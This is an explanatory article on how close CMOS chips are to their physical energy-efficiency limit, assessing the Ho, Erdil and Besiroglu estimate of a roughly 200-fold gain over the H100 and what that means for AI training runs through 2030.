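# Can today's silicon technology support much larger AI training runs through 2030, and what if hardware research yields less?

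## What is CMOS scaling, and how does it affect the size of a training run?

Complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS) technology is the method of making transistors used in almost every digital chip, from phone processors to the accelerators that train AI models. Manufacturers have been shrinking CMOS transistors for decades, and chips have come to hold more of them, use less energy per operation and cost less for the work they do. "CMOS scaling" can mean any of these improvements. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months on one calculation. The electricity that reaches the chips and the amount they can compute per joule together limit the size of that calculation. The energy a CMOS chip needs per operation cannot fall forever, so this source of growth must eventually stop.

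### Why a switch uses energy

A transistor is an electrical switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. CMOS circuits use transistors in complementary pairs: one kind conducts when its gate voltage is high, the other when it is low. Whatever the input, one transistor in the pair blocks the path from the power supply to ground, so a substantial current flows only briefly, while the output changes. CMOS displaced an earlier technology, nMOS, in the 1980s. In nMOS chips, current flowed for as long as certain outputs stayed low, and the last large ones dissipated over ten watts. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) estimates that a CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS chip. Its peak currents were just as large, but they lasted only about a twentieth of a clock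 cycle.

Changing a transistor's output still takes energy. The wire at the output holds electric charge, as a small capacitor does. To turn a 0 into a 1, the chip charges that capacitor, which then stores an energy of ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V is the supply voltage. About the same amount turns into heat in the transistor during charging, and the stored energy turns into heat when the output goes back to 0. A full cycle therefore uses CV².

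*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the capacitance of on-chip wire at about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Charging one millimetre of wire at today's supply of roughly 0.7 volts therefore takes about 0.05 picojoules (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). This is a tiny amount of energy, but it adds up across a whole chip. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that most estimates in this field use as a baseline, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Only about a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick, yet the chip has a rated power of 700 watts.

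Ho and colleagues count a processor as CMOS if it works digitally, represents its states by electric charge, loses the energy of each switching event as heat, keeps memory and logic apart, and contains no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon-nanotube wires. The H100 meets this definition, as do nearly all other processors on sale, including those whose transistors have a raised fin instead of a flat channel. Optical computers fall outside it, as do "adiabatic" circuits, which would recover part of the charge instead of wasting it, so a limit on CMOS does not necessarily apply to them.

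### Three trends under one name

Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. His observation linked density to price. Density has kept rising, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to industry figures in *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk. More transistors in the same area allow more arithmetic units side by side, but Moore's law doesn't imply that the chip can power them all without overheating.

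For about thirty years, a different regularity, Dennard scaling, took care of that. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM, working on transistors about a micrometre in size, asked what happens if engineers shrink every dimension and voltage by the same factor, κ. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains the answer, with κ typically 1.4 for each new generation of chips.

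| Quantity | Change | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates per unit of area | κ² | 2 times as many |
| Clock rate | κ | 1.4 times as fast |
| Capacitance per gate | 1/κ | 0.71 of the old value |
| Supply voltage squared | 1/κ² | 0.51 of the old value |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 1/κ³ | 0.36 of the old value |

Power per unit of area scales with the number of gates in that area times the capacitance, the clock rate and the voltage squared, or κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1. So a new generation could have twice the gates in the same area and run them 40% faster without giving off more heat per square millimetre.

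In practice, chipmakers didn't follow Dennard's rule exactly. They kept the supply voltage at 5 volts into the early 1990s so that new parts would work in old systems. Once voltages started to fall, designers roughly doubled clock rates each generation, instead of raising them by the rule's factor of 1.4. Horowitz and colleagues report that power density rose thirtyfold while voltages were roughly following the rule.

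The rule broke down because of leakage. A transistor is supposed to be off below its threshold voltage, but a little current still gets through. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered, by a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts at room temperature in the best case. The rate depends on the thermal energy of the electrons, which does not fall when the transistor shrinks. By the early 2000s leakage had become a noticeable share of the power budget, so designers could no longer lower the threshold freely. Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold makes the transistor slow. Horowitz and colleagues date the change to the 130-nanometre generation, and somewhat earlier for fast microprocessors.

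Energy per switch is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, and the savings from lowering that voltage have shrunk. Between the 0.5-micrometre generation of the mid-1990s and the 130-nanometre generation, the supply fell from 5 volts to about 1.3, which alone cut the energy per switch by a factor of about fifteen. Over the next two decades, it fell to about 0.7 volts, which cut the energy by a further factor of only three and a half. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Asterisk notes, which is why people usually date the end of Dennard scaling to the mid-2000s. Designers turned to parallelism instead. Two units at half speed do the work of one at full speed and use less energy, provided that the task can be split between them, and neural network training splits extremely well.

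Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes the growth in computation per joule, whatever the source of the improvement. It isn't specific to CMOS, since the series begins with vacuum tubes. In the version that Ho and colleagues cite, computation per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since. That slowdown reduces the efficiency gain over a decade from about 100-fold to about 13-fold.

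In *Efficiency's brief reprieve*, Koomey (2015) gives the 2.7-year doubling time for computers at peak output. He expected "typical-use" efficiency to double faster, about every 1.5 years, because laptops and desktops are idle much of the time and standby power was falling quickly. Chips in a training run work close to peak output, so the peak figure is the relevant one. The energy efficiency of AI accelerators has improved a little faster than that of computers in general. It doubles every two years, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.

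### What counts as one operation

Measuring computation per joule requires a unit of computation. For AI chips, the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. The number of bits in each number is its precision. FP16, a 16-bit format, has about 65,000 possible bit patterns, while FP8 has 256 and FP4 has 16.

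Using fewer bits saves energy because a multiplier's size falls faster than the number of bits it handles. The circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication, so its size grows with the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues count 368 transistors in a 4-bit multiplier and round this down to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole can save a few. A 16-bit multiplier of the same design needs sixteen times as many, about 4,800. One FP16 operation should then ideally use as much energy as sixteen FP4 operations.

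A whole chip will probably gain less than that, because moving a number takes a lot of energy, and that energy grows only in proportion to the number's bits. The same paper lists about 5 picojoules for fetching a single bit from main memory, compared with 0.15 picojoules for a complete FP16 operation.

FLOP/J figures can therefore be compared directly only if they use the same number format. The H100 performs about 10^15 FP16 operations per second at 700 watts, which is 1.4×10^12 FLOP/J. Ho and colleagues estimate a ceiling for CMOS of 4.7×10^15 FLOP/J, but in FP4. After conversion to a common format, that ceiling is about 200 times the H100's efficiency. Dividing the two figures without converting them would give 3,400 times.

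Historical trends carry the same risk. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, holds the number format fixed at 16 bits and finds that speed grew 36% a year, with extra gains from number formats and circuits made for machine learning. A chart that switches to formats with fewer bits over the years will show faster growth. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes only two halvings, so those extra gains cannot continue for long.

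### Two ways to count a training run

A neural network is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, the developer's software feeds it data, measures how wrong its output is, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a great many times. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, so the natural measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total count of FLOP from start to finish. Asterisk gives the basic identity, here in slightly different words:

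**Training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips often wait for data from memory or results from other chips. In 2023 Asterisk put it at 30 to 75% at best, falling as the number of chips grows because communication between them takes a larger share of the time.

An equivalent identity starts from the electricity supply:

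**Training FLOP = facility power × share of power reaching the chips × FLOP/J × utilisation × seconds**

The share is less than one because cooling, networking equipment and losses in power conversion take some of the electricity.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s in FP16 for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. By the first identity the run comes to 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6, or about 3.5×10^25 FLOP. At 700 watts each, the chips draw 7 megawatts. If 70% of the facility's power reaches them, the facility needs 10 megawatts, and the second identity reads 10^7 × 0.7 × 1.43×10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6. That is again about 3.5×10^25. The agreement is no accident, since FLOP/J is a chip's speed divided by its power, and the power cancels. (Both calculations assume that a chip draws its full rated power even while it waits. Real chips may draw less, in which case the same facility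 could hold a few more of them.)

The power version is more useful for forecasting because it uses only the power, time, utilisation and FLOP/J. It doesn't require the speed of a single chip in 2030 or the number of chips that will fit in a building, which nobody knows.

### The part that better chips play

A developer can make a training run larger by installing more chips and finding the power for them, running them for longer, keeping them busier, or buying chips that do more computation per joule. CMOS scaling, in the energy sense, provides only the last of these, and it has not been the largest contributor recently. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that hardware efficiency improves by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year. That leaves a factor of about 3.6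 a year for everything else.

A more energy-efficient chip is also not always a cheaper way to compute. At 2023 prices, Ho and colleagues put the cost of an H100 at about $30,000, plus about $3,000 for five years of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the chip's energy efficiency at the same price and speed would lower that total by less than 5%, while halving its purchase price would lower it by 45%. Price-performance (computing speed per dollar of hardware) therefore matters far more than energy efficiency to a developer limited by money. Energy efficiency matters more to a developer that has the money but cannot get a bigger grid connection, because it would have no power to run additional chips, however cheap they were.

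Performance per dollar and FLOP/J can also move separately, because a chip's price includes the seller's margin and depends on demand. In Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, a dollar spent on H100s in early 2023 bought about 0.8 times as much performance as it did at the chip's 2025 price, although the chip and its FLOP/J had not changed. For AI chips as a whole, performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Growth across both periods averages 49% a year.

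In the long run, energy limits how far the price of computation can fall. Even if the chip were free, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour buys 36 megajoules, enough for an H100 to perform at most 5×10^19 FP16 operations.

There are two questions about CMOS and training runs. The first is how much larger a run could become, with the same power and time, before CMOS chips reach the physical ceiling on FLOP/J. The second is how much of that improvement will arrive by 2030. Disappointing hardware research would slow progress toward the ceiling but not change it, and developers would then have to make up the difference with more power or longer runs.

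## How far are today's chips from the energy limit of CMOS?

The central estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* is that CMOS chips can become about 200 times more energy-efficient than the H100. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu call their estimate a first pass and aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. Earlier analyses of this limit mostly counted the energy of switching transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu also count the energy of charging the wires between transistors, which is probably the larger share today. In 2004, Magen and colleagues traced about half of a processor's switching power to its wires. That share has probably grown since, because smaller transistors need less energy while the capacitance of a millimetre of wire hasn't changed.

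### The model

The energy of one FLOP has two parts:

**Energy per FLOP = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²**

The first part covers the transistors, where Q_S is the heat that one transistor gives off when it switches and N_T is the number of transistors that switch per FLOP. The second part covers the wires, where C_L is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire that the chip has to charge, N is the number of those wires per FLOP, and V is the supply voltage. C_L × L × N is the total capacitance C, so the second part equals CV², the energy for a full cycle of charging and discharging. One divided by the sum of the two parts gives the efficiency in FLOP/J.

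For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose the lowest and highest values they thought a fully optimised chip might have, assuming 4-bit arithmetic at room temperature.

| Quantity | Range at the limit | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q_S | 3×10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 10^-16 to 10^-13 J per gate |
| Switches per FLOP, N_T | 30 to 3,000 (FP4) | about 15,000 (FP16, H100) |
| Wire capacitance, C_L | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
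| Average wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 (FP4) | about 15,000 (FP16, H100) |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 V |

### Switching the transistors

The floor for Q_S comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 3×10^-21 joules. (The paper prints 4×10^-21, which is kT without the factor of ln 2. The ranges are far too wide for this to matter.)

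A transistor working at the Landauer limit would be useless, because random thermal motion would keep flipping it. In the simplest model, heat carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E with probability e^(−E/kT), which is one half at the Landauer limit, where E is kT ln 2. An H100 makes about 1.5×10^19 switches a second, so holding it to about one error a second would take a barrier of about 44 kT, or 1.8×10^-19 joules. Ho and colleagues allow one to two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit for reliability. They slightly raised the top of the range from previous analyses, which was 3×10^-20 to 6×10^-19 joules. The simple model's 44 kT is close to the middle of their range on a logarithmic scale.

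The range for N_T is based on the 4-bit multiplier, which has 16 AND gates with 6 transistors each, 8 full adders with 28 each and 4 half adders with 12 each. That makes 368 transistors, rounded down to 300. The lowest plausible figure, 30 switches per FLOP, assumes that only a tenth of them switch at each clock tick. The highest, 3,000, assumes ten times as many transistors, all switching at each tick.

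That tenfold overhead is an estimate based on the H100. Multiplying the chip's transistor count by its clock rate and dividing by its FP16 speed gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. Some of those transistors serve other number formats, but the paper's guess is that at least a third of the circuitry serves FP16. A third of 148,000 is about ten times the 4,800 transistors in an ideal 16-bit multiplier.

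If wires cost nothing, these ranges would put the ceiling somewhere between 3.3×10^14 and 1.1×10^18 FLOP/J.

### Charging the wires

The capacitance of on-chip wire has barely changed. Industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022 all put it at around 2 picofarads per centimetre, and the 2022 edition forecasts no fall over the following fifteen years. Engineers could lower it by making the wires thinner, but then resistance rises faster than capacitance falls, and signals slow down. They could also use an insulator with a lower dielectric constant. Silicon dioxide has a constant of about 4 and empty space has 1, so this could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the materials with the lowest constants are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart would also lower capacitance, but it makes the chip larger. Ho and colleagues still allow for a tenfold reduction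 at the favourable end of their range, which they describe as optimistic.

They estimated wire length by working backwards from the H100's power. At 700 watts and 1.83 billion clock ticks a second, the chip uses 3.8×10^-7 joules per tick. If all of this energy goes into charging wires to 1 volt, and a tenth of the 80 billion transistors each charge one wire per tick, the average wire must be 240 nanometres long. That is five times the gate pitch (the distance between the gates of neighbouring transistors), which is about 48 nanometres in the newest chips they considered.

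They then assumed that the factor of five would hold as transistors shrink. The 2022 roadmap's forecast of a 38-nanometre gate pitch by 2037 gives the upper end of the range, 190 nanometres. For the lower end, 12.5 nanometres, they assumed a gate pitch of 2.5 nanometres and a gate 0.5 nanometres long, about the width of one repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

The paper misprints the H100's transistor count as 8×10^11 in its wire calculation. The correct number is 8×10^10, which appears elsewhere in the paper and which NVIDIA (2024) confirms in its slides on the later Blackwell chips. The calculation gives 240 nanometres with the correct number, but would give 24 with the misprint.

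The equation also has V where the model requires V². The two are equal at the assumed 1 volt, but the supply is nearer 0.7 volts, and using V² at that voltage makes the average wire about 490 nanometres long, or ten gate pitches. Doubling the whole range for L to match would lower the central estimate of the ceiling by about a third. The calculation also assigns all 700 watts to wires, although some of that power goes to the transistors and memory. This overstates the length and partly offsets the voltage error.

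Supply voltage matters most in the wire term because it is squared. In theory, a CMOS gate can work at 36 millivolts. (The paper's formula for this limit is missing a logarithm and would give about 104 millivolts.) But a transistor's current changes by at most a factor of ten for every 60 millivolts, so at 36 millivolts the "on" current is only about four times the "off" current. The error correction a processor would need at that voltage would probably use up the energy savings.

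A 2005 analysis by Zhai and colleagues found that a 16-bit multiplier uses the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Another analysis puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts needed to keep leakage down and 0.3 to drive enough current. Ho and colleagues, who cite both analyses, settled on a range from 0.1 volts, low enough to include Zhai's result, to 0.6 volts, the roadmap's projection.

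### The losses it leaves out

When a CMOS gate switches, both of its transistors briefly conduct, and some current flows straight from the supply to ground. For a simple inverter, this short-circuit loss is about 20 femtojoules (20 × 10^-15 joules), compared with 100 femtojoules for charging and discharging the output. The model omits this loss because including it would change the total by a factor of at most 1.5. Keeping a bit stored in memory takes even less energy.

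Leakage is harder to dismiss. Older flat transistors leaked about 10 nanoamps each, so a chip with 80 billion of them would waste 520 watts while idle. In its roadmaps from the early 2000s, the industry predicted that leakage would soon dominate processor power. It didn't, largely because manufacturers switched to FinFETs, which have a raised fin and leak far less. Ho and colleagues cite a measurement equivalent to 2×10^-13 amps per transistor, or about 0.01 watts for the whole chip. They think better FinFETs could reduce this to between 4 and 24 microwatts. They conclude that leakage hardly affects the ceiling, but only if the supply voltage stays high enough.

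### The result and its spread

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges using Monte Carlo sampling. They drew a random value for every quantity, calculated the FLOP/J, and repeated this many times. They drew each value from a log-uniform distribution, in which a value between 10 and 100 is as likely as one between 100 and 1,000.

Wire capacitance, wire length and voltage may depend on one another, but nobody knows how. To allow for this, the paper uses a method it calls crude, drawing correlated random numbers from a multivariate normal distribution and converting them into positions within the three ranges. The strength of the correlation is also random, averaging about 0.4, and the direction of the mapping is reversed half the time because it isn't known which way the quantities would move together. Allowing for dependence widened the distribution somewhat.

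The geometric mean of the results is 4.7×10^15 FP4 operations per joule, or 2.9×10^14 in FP16, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues treat this as a median, with an even chance that progress stops before reaching it. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction, and in their summary of the paper they put the remaining room for improvement at 50 to 1,000 times.

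The ranges permit much more extreme outcomes. The ceiling would be almost exactly the H100's present efficiency if every quantity took its worst value, and about 45,000 times higher if every quantity took its best.

The published range for the wire term also uses V where it should use V². The paper gives 1.5×10^13 to 1.3×10^18 FLOP/J, but the correct formula with the stated parameters gives 2.4×10^13 to 1.3×10^19. The error doesn't seem to affect the headline result. In a rough recalculation with independent draws, the geometric mean is about 5×10^15 with V² and half that with V, so the simulation itself probably used the correct formula.

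### A year of the world's energy

To estimate how large a training run that ceiling would allow, Ho and colleagues imagined a year-long run that consumes as much energy as the whole world did in 2021, about 5×10^20 joules of primary energy. That includes all the oil, gas and coal burnt for transport, heating and industry as well as for electricity.

**2.9×10^14 FLOP/J × 5×10^20 J ≈ 1.5×10^35 FLOP**

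They round this to 10^35, about ten billion times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4. They conclude that CMOS is probably efficient enough for much larger training runs than those of 2023, "if annual energy costs are the only consideration". They note that this leaves out other constraints, including the cost of such a run and the difficulty of building large enough clusters. They think going beyond 10^35 would probably take a radical change, such as circuits that recover their charge.

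Most of the ten-billion-fold increase comes from the assumed energy supply. H100s given the same energy could perform 7×10^32 operations, and better chips add the remaining factor of 207. The calculation also assumes that chips run at full speed all year and that no energy goes to cooling or is lost in power conversion. The limit is proportional to the energy available, so a developer with a thousandth of the world's supply, still a constant 16 gigawatts, could perform at most about 10^32 FLOP. The 10^35 figure is therefore an upper bound for CMOS with an unrealistic amount of energy, and is of little use for estimating how large a run anyone could carry out.

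At the same ceiling, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would power about 10^22 FP16 operations, 207 times as many as on an H100.

### How low can the voltage go?

All the ranges are judgements, and a log-uniform draw gives the optimistic half of each range as much weight as the pessimistic half. For wire capacitance and supply voltage, that weighting seems too optimistic. The midpoint for capacitance is about a third of today's value, although capacitance hasn't fallen in well over a decade and the roadmap shows no future change. The midpoint for voltage is about 0.24 volts.

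*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, an essay by a physicist, explains why ordinary transistors need about 0.5 volts. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross it. The barrier is high enough for reliable switching at around 20 times kT/q, where q is the charge of one electron, or about 0.5 volts at room temperature. This matches the higher of the two practical minimums in the paper.

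The estimated gain depends heavily on the assumed supply voltage and capacitance. In rough recalculations, fixing the supply at 0.5 volts and leaving the other ranges unchanged reduces the central estimate of the gain from 207-fold to about 90-fold. Fixing only the capacitance, at today's 2 picofarads per centimetre, reduces it to about 110-fold. Fixing both reduces it to about 40-fold.

Low voltage also makes leakage significant again. To keep a transistor fast on a 0.25-volt supply, designers would have to lower its threshold voltage too, and lowering it by 240 millivolts would multiply the leakage by at least 10,000. 80 billion of the FinFETs in the paper's example would then lose about 40 watts to leakage, while matching the H100's FP16 speed at the central ceiling would take only about 3.4 watts in total. The model's assumptions of low voltage and negligible leakage are therefore compatible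 only if the chip runs slowly. Ho and colleagues list a proper treatment of leakage at low voltages among the improvements still to make.

Running chips slowly to save energy means buying more of them. *A 95.6-TOPS/W Deep Learning Inference Accelerator* (Keller, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2023) describes an Nvidia test chip that is most efficient at 0.46 volts. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the chip's range as 0.46 to 1.05 volts and 152 to 1,760 megahertz. The lowest voltage presumably goes with the slowest clock, so a developer using it would need many more chips to finish the same run in the same time. At the H100 prices in the paper, hardware costs ten times as much as the electricity it uses over five years. A developer facing those prices would choose the faster clock and pay for the extra electricity. Chips may therefore never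 get close to their physical efficiency limit unless silicon becomes much cheaper relative to power.

### Memory

The model's count of wires comes from the arithmetic circuit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real chips also move numbers through longer wires, to and from memory, and say they treated the arithmetic unit's wires as representative to get an upper bound on efficiency. But moving data can take much more energy than arithmetic. In energy figures that Dally presents for an older, 45-nanometre process, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, reading one 32-bit number from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes 5, and reading it from main memory takes 640.

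By a rough calculation, this could limit the H100's efficiency gain to about fivefold at full memory traffic. The chip can read 3.4 terabytes a second from its main memory, which takes about 136 watts at the paper's figure of 5 picojoules per bit. That is a fifth of the chip's rated power, and if memory didn't change, it would remain even if everything else on the chip used no energy.

Training can need less memory traffic than that, because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times once it is on the chip. Fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80 picojoules, as much energy as 23,000 FP16 operations would take at the central ceiling. An H100 running at full speed and full memory traffic does about 600 operations for each number it fetches. For memory to use no more energy than arithmetic at that ceiling, chips would need about forty times as much reuse, a fortieth of the energy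 per bit, or a combination of smaller improvements in both. Larger on-chip memories and shorter connections to main memory would help. The model includes neither the energy used by memory traffic nor these ways to reduce it, and omitting that energy makes its ceiling too high.

### Is one FP16 operation worth sixteen in FP4?

The 207-fold figure depends on the rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Multiplication follows this rule closely. In Dally's figures, an 8-bit integer multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit one takes 3.1, close to the sixteenfold increase that the rule predicts. But the energy of an addition grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits, from 0.03 picojoules at 8 bits to 0.1 at 32.

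Whole chips behave more like the adder. At the same rated power, the H100 is only twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, where the square rule would give four times. NVIDIA lists its GB200, which combines two Blackwell processors with a conventional processor, at 20 petaFLOP/s (20 × 10^15 FLOP/s) in FP8 and 40 in FP4, again a doubling. These ratings suggest that much of the energy used per operation doesn't fall with the square of the number of bits, though they don't measure that energy directly.

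Alone, this would improve the outlook. If an FP16 operation needs only four times the energy of an FP4 one, the ceiling of 4.7×10^15 FP4/J converts to 1.2×10^15 FP16/J, over 800 times the H100's efficiency. But the 4-bit ceiling is an estimate for a chip whose overhead is at most ten times a very small multiplier. If overhead shrinks more slowly than the multiplier, a 4-bit chip has proportionally more overhead, and 4.7×10^15 is too high. The conversion could be wrong in either direction.

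Comparing 4-bit chips with the 4-bit ceiling avoids the problem. Keller and colleagues' chip performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts, about 1/49 of the central ceiling. At its normal 0.67 volts, running the language model BERT-Base, it performs 38.7 trillion per joule, about 1/120 of the ceiling.

The test chip was tiny, at 0.153 square millimetres, and only ran finished models, using 4-bit integers. The higher figure comes from a benchmark in which half the inputs were zeros. Training needs more precision in places and moves far more data. Still, the test chip and the H100 have much the same transistors, because both were made with 5-nanometre-class processes. Under the square rule, the H100's efficiency is equivalent to 2.3×10^13 FP4/J. The test chip is 1.7 times as efficient at its normal voltage and about four times as efficient at its lowest. Specialised design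 and lower voltage could therefore supply a small part of the 207-fold gain without smaller transistors.

### What the definition keeps out

The paper's definition of CMOS excludes several technologies that would reduce the losses that set the limit. Adiabatic (reversible) logic would cut switching losses, and optical links or carbon nanotubes could replace some of the metal wires. In-memory computing would avoid many transfers by doing arithmetic where the numbers are stored. The definition also excludes analogue circuits and devices that store information in electron spin.

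The wire term in particular is set by the CMOS transistor rather than by physics. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* estimates that a signal of about 0.7 millivolts could reliably send a bit down an on-chip wire. Chips use hundreds of times more voltage because the transistor at the far end won't switch otherwise. Since energy grows with the square of the voltage, they use up to a million times more energy than the wire itself requires. A different kind of switch could remove most of that loss. The essay describes several candidates, some demonstrated in the lab, but its author doesn't expect any to reach commercial chips soon.

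### A calculation of when the limit would bind

Ho and colleagues don't attach a date to their ceiling, but past growth rates give a rough one. Leading AI chips have improved by about 40% a year, and Epoch AI puts the figure for a broader set of chips used for machine learning at 26%. Take growth factors of 1.4 and 1.28 a year as the fast and slow cases. The time needed for a 207-fold gain is then:

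- **at 1.4 times a year:** ln 207 / ln 1.4 ≈ 16 years
- **at 1.28 times a year:** ln 207 / ln 1.28 ≈ 22 years

If we count from 2022, when Nvidia introduced the H100, CMOS would reach the central estimate of its efficiency limit between about 2038 and 2044. Chipmakers have already made a little of that progress. According to Epoch AI, Meta's MTIA accelerator had reached 2.1×10^12 FP16 operations per joule by October 2024, one and a half times the H100's efficiency.

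The estimate is uncertain enough that chips could reach the limit by 2030. Between 2022 and 2030, efficiency would grow to about 7 times that of the H100 in the slow case and 15 times in the fast one. If the logarithm of the limit is normally distributed with the paper's mean and standard deviation, the chance of reaching the limit by then is about 2% in the slow case and 5% in the fast one.

These probabilities depend on the ranges assumed for the inputs. With the supply held at 0.5 volts and the wire capacitance at today's value, the central gain of 40-fold would last 11 to 15 years, until between 2033 and 2037, and the chance of reaching the ceiling before 2030 would rise to roughly 10 to 25%. Including the energy that memory uses would raise that chance further. Each further gain will probably be harder to get as chips approach the ceiling, so efficiency growth could slow years before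 any of these dates.

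## Do other estimates of the limit agree?

Published estimates of how much better chips can get range from a factor of two to about three million, mostly because they measure different things, such as the number of transistors in a square millimetre, the speed of a whole chip or the energy of one signal. Few can be compared directly with the 207-fold gain in FLOP/J that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated. The independent energy estimates for ordinary CMOS are lower than theirs.

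### Speed per chip

Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu forecast the speed of graphics processors (GPUs, the family of chips that includes the H100) in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of cores (the small processing units that a GPU runs in parallel) explain almost all of the growth in speed. They extended both trends until each hit a limit.

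They put the limit on transistor size between 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and 3 nanometres. After transistors stop shrinking, the number of cores can keep rising for a while because designers can build each core from fewer transistors. The assumed limit on transistors per core falls mostly between 600,000, the lowest figure for any GPU in the dataset, and about 2.4 million, the lowest for GPUs used for machine learning.

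Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. In the median run, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and speed stops growing in 2033. The plateau begins between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit precision (FP32).

Chips on sale have already reached the bottom of that range. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 graphics card at about 1.05×10^14 FP32 operations per second, and AMD rates its MI355X accelerator at about 1.6×10^14. Both came out in 2025. If the forecast is right, FP32 speed can grow at most about another sixfold. The predicted plateau starts in 2027 at the earliest, so these chips can't yet show whether it will happen.

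Even a correct forecast would have little bearing on AI training, because the model leaves out tensor cores, the matrix-multiplying circuits that do most of the arithmetic in a training run. The H100 used them to reach 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 in 2022. AI chips could keep getting faster even if FP32 speed stayed flat for a decade.

The size limit is also less certain than it looks. The model measures size by the name of the manufacturing process, such as "5-nanometre", and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu defend this by showing that the name has closely tracked the transistor's smallest dimension. But the number in the name can keep falling after transistors stop shrinking. The Belgian research centre imec, which works with most large chipmakers, plans a "0.3-nanometre" generation for 2038, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. That is less than half the model's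 hard lower limit, though neighbouring gates would still be 39 nanometres apart.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also express their plateau as 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar over three years of use. This seems to be a mistake, because a GPU running at 10^14 FLOP/s for three years performs about 10^22 operations in total, so the figure would be right only if the GPU cost one dollar. For a $10,000 GPU, it would be 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar.

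### Transistors per square millimetre

In 2021 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac argued that chips could become far denser than most people in the industry assumed. Epoch AI summarises the claim as a 20- to 100-fold improvement, depending on whether manufacturers can stack layers of transistors without losing too much space to wiring and power. The lower figure comes from the industry roadmap at the time, which implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028. Nvidia's GPUs in 2021 had about 50 million. Veedrac's own figures for stacking were well above 100-fold. Flash memory makers were already selling chips with 144 layers, and Veedrac considered logic chips with 100.

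In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, Veedrac graded the argument and found stacked logic still too speculative to judge. The roadmap's date for a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance between neighbouring parallel lines) has slipped from 2028 to 2033. On-chip memory had barely shrunk, a problem Veedrac admits to having underrated. SemiWiki expects logic density to reach about 757 million transistors per square millimetre by 2034, which is seven or eight times the H100's roughly 100 million but still below the level Veedrac took from the roadmap for 2028.

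The roadmap is the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which the engineering association IEEE publishes. Ho and colleagues took their 38-nanometre gate pitch for 2037 from its chapter on logic and memory, IEEE's *More Moore* (2022). That pitch is only about a fifth below the 48 nanometres of the newest chips they considered.

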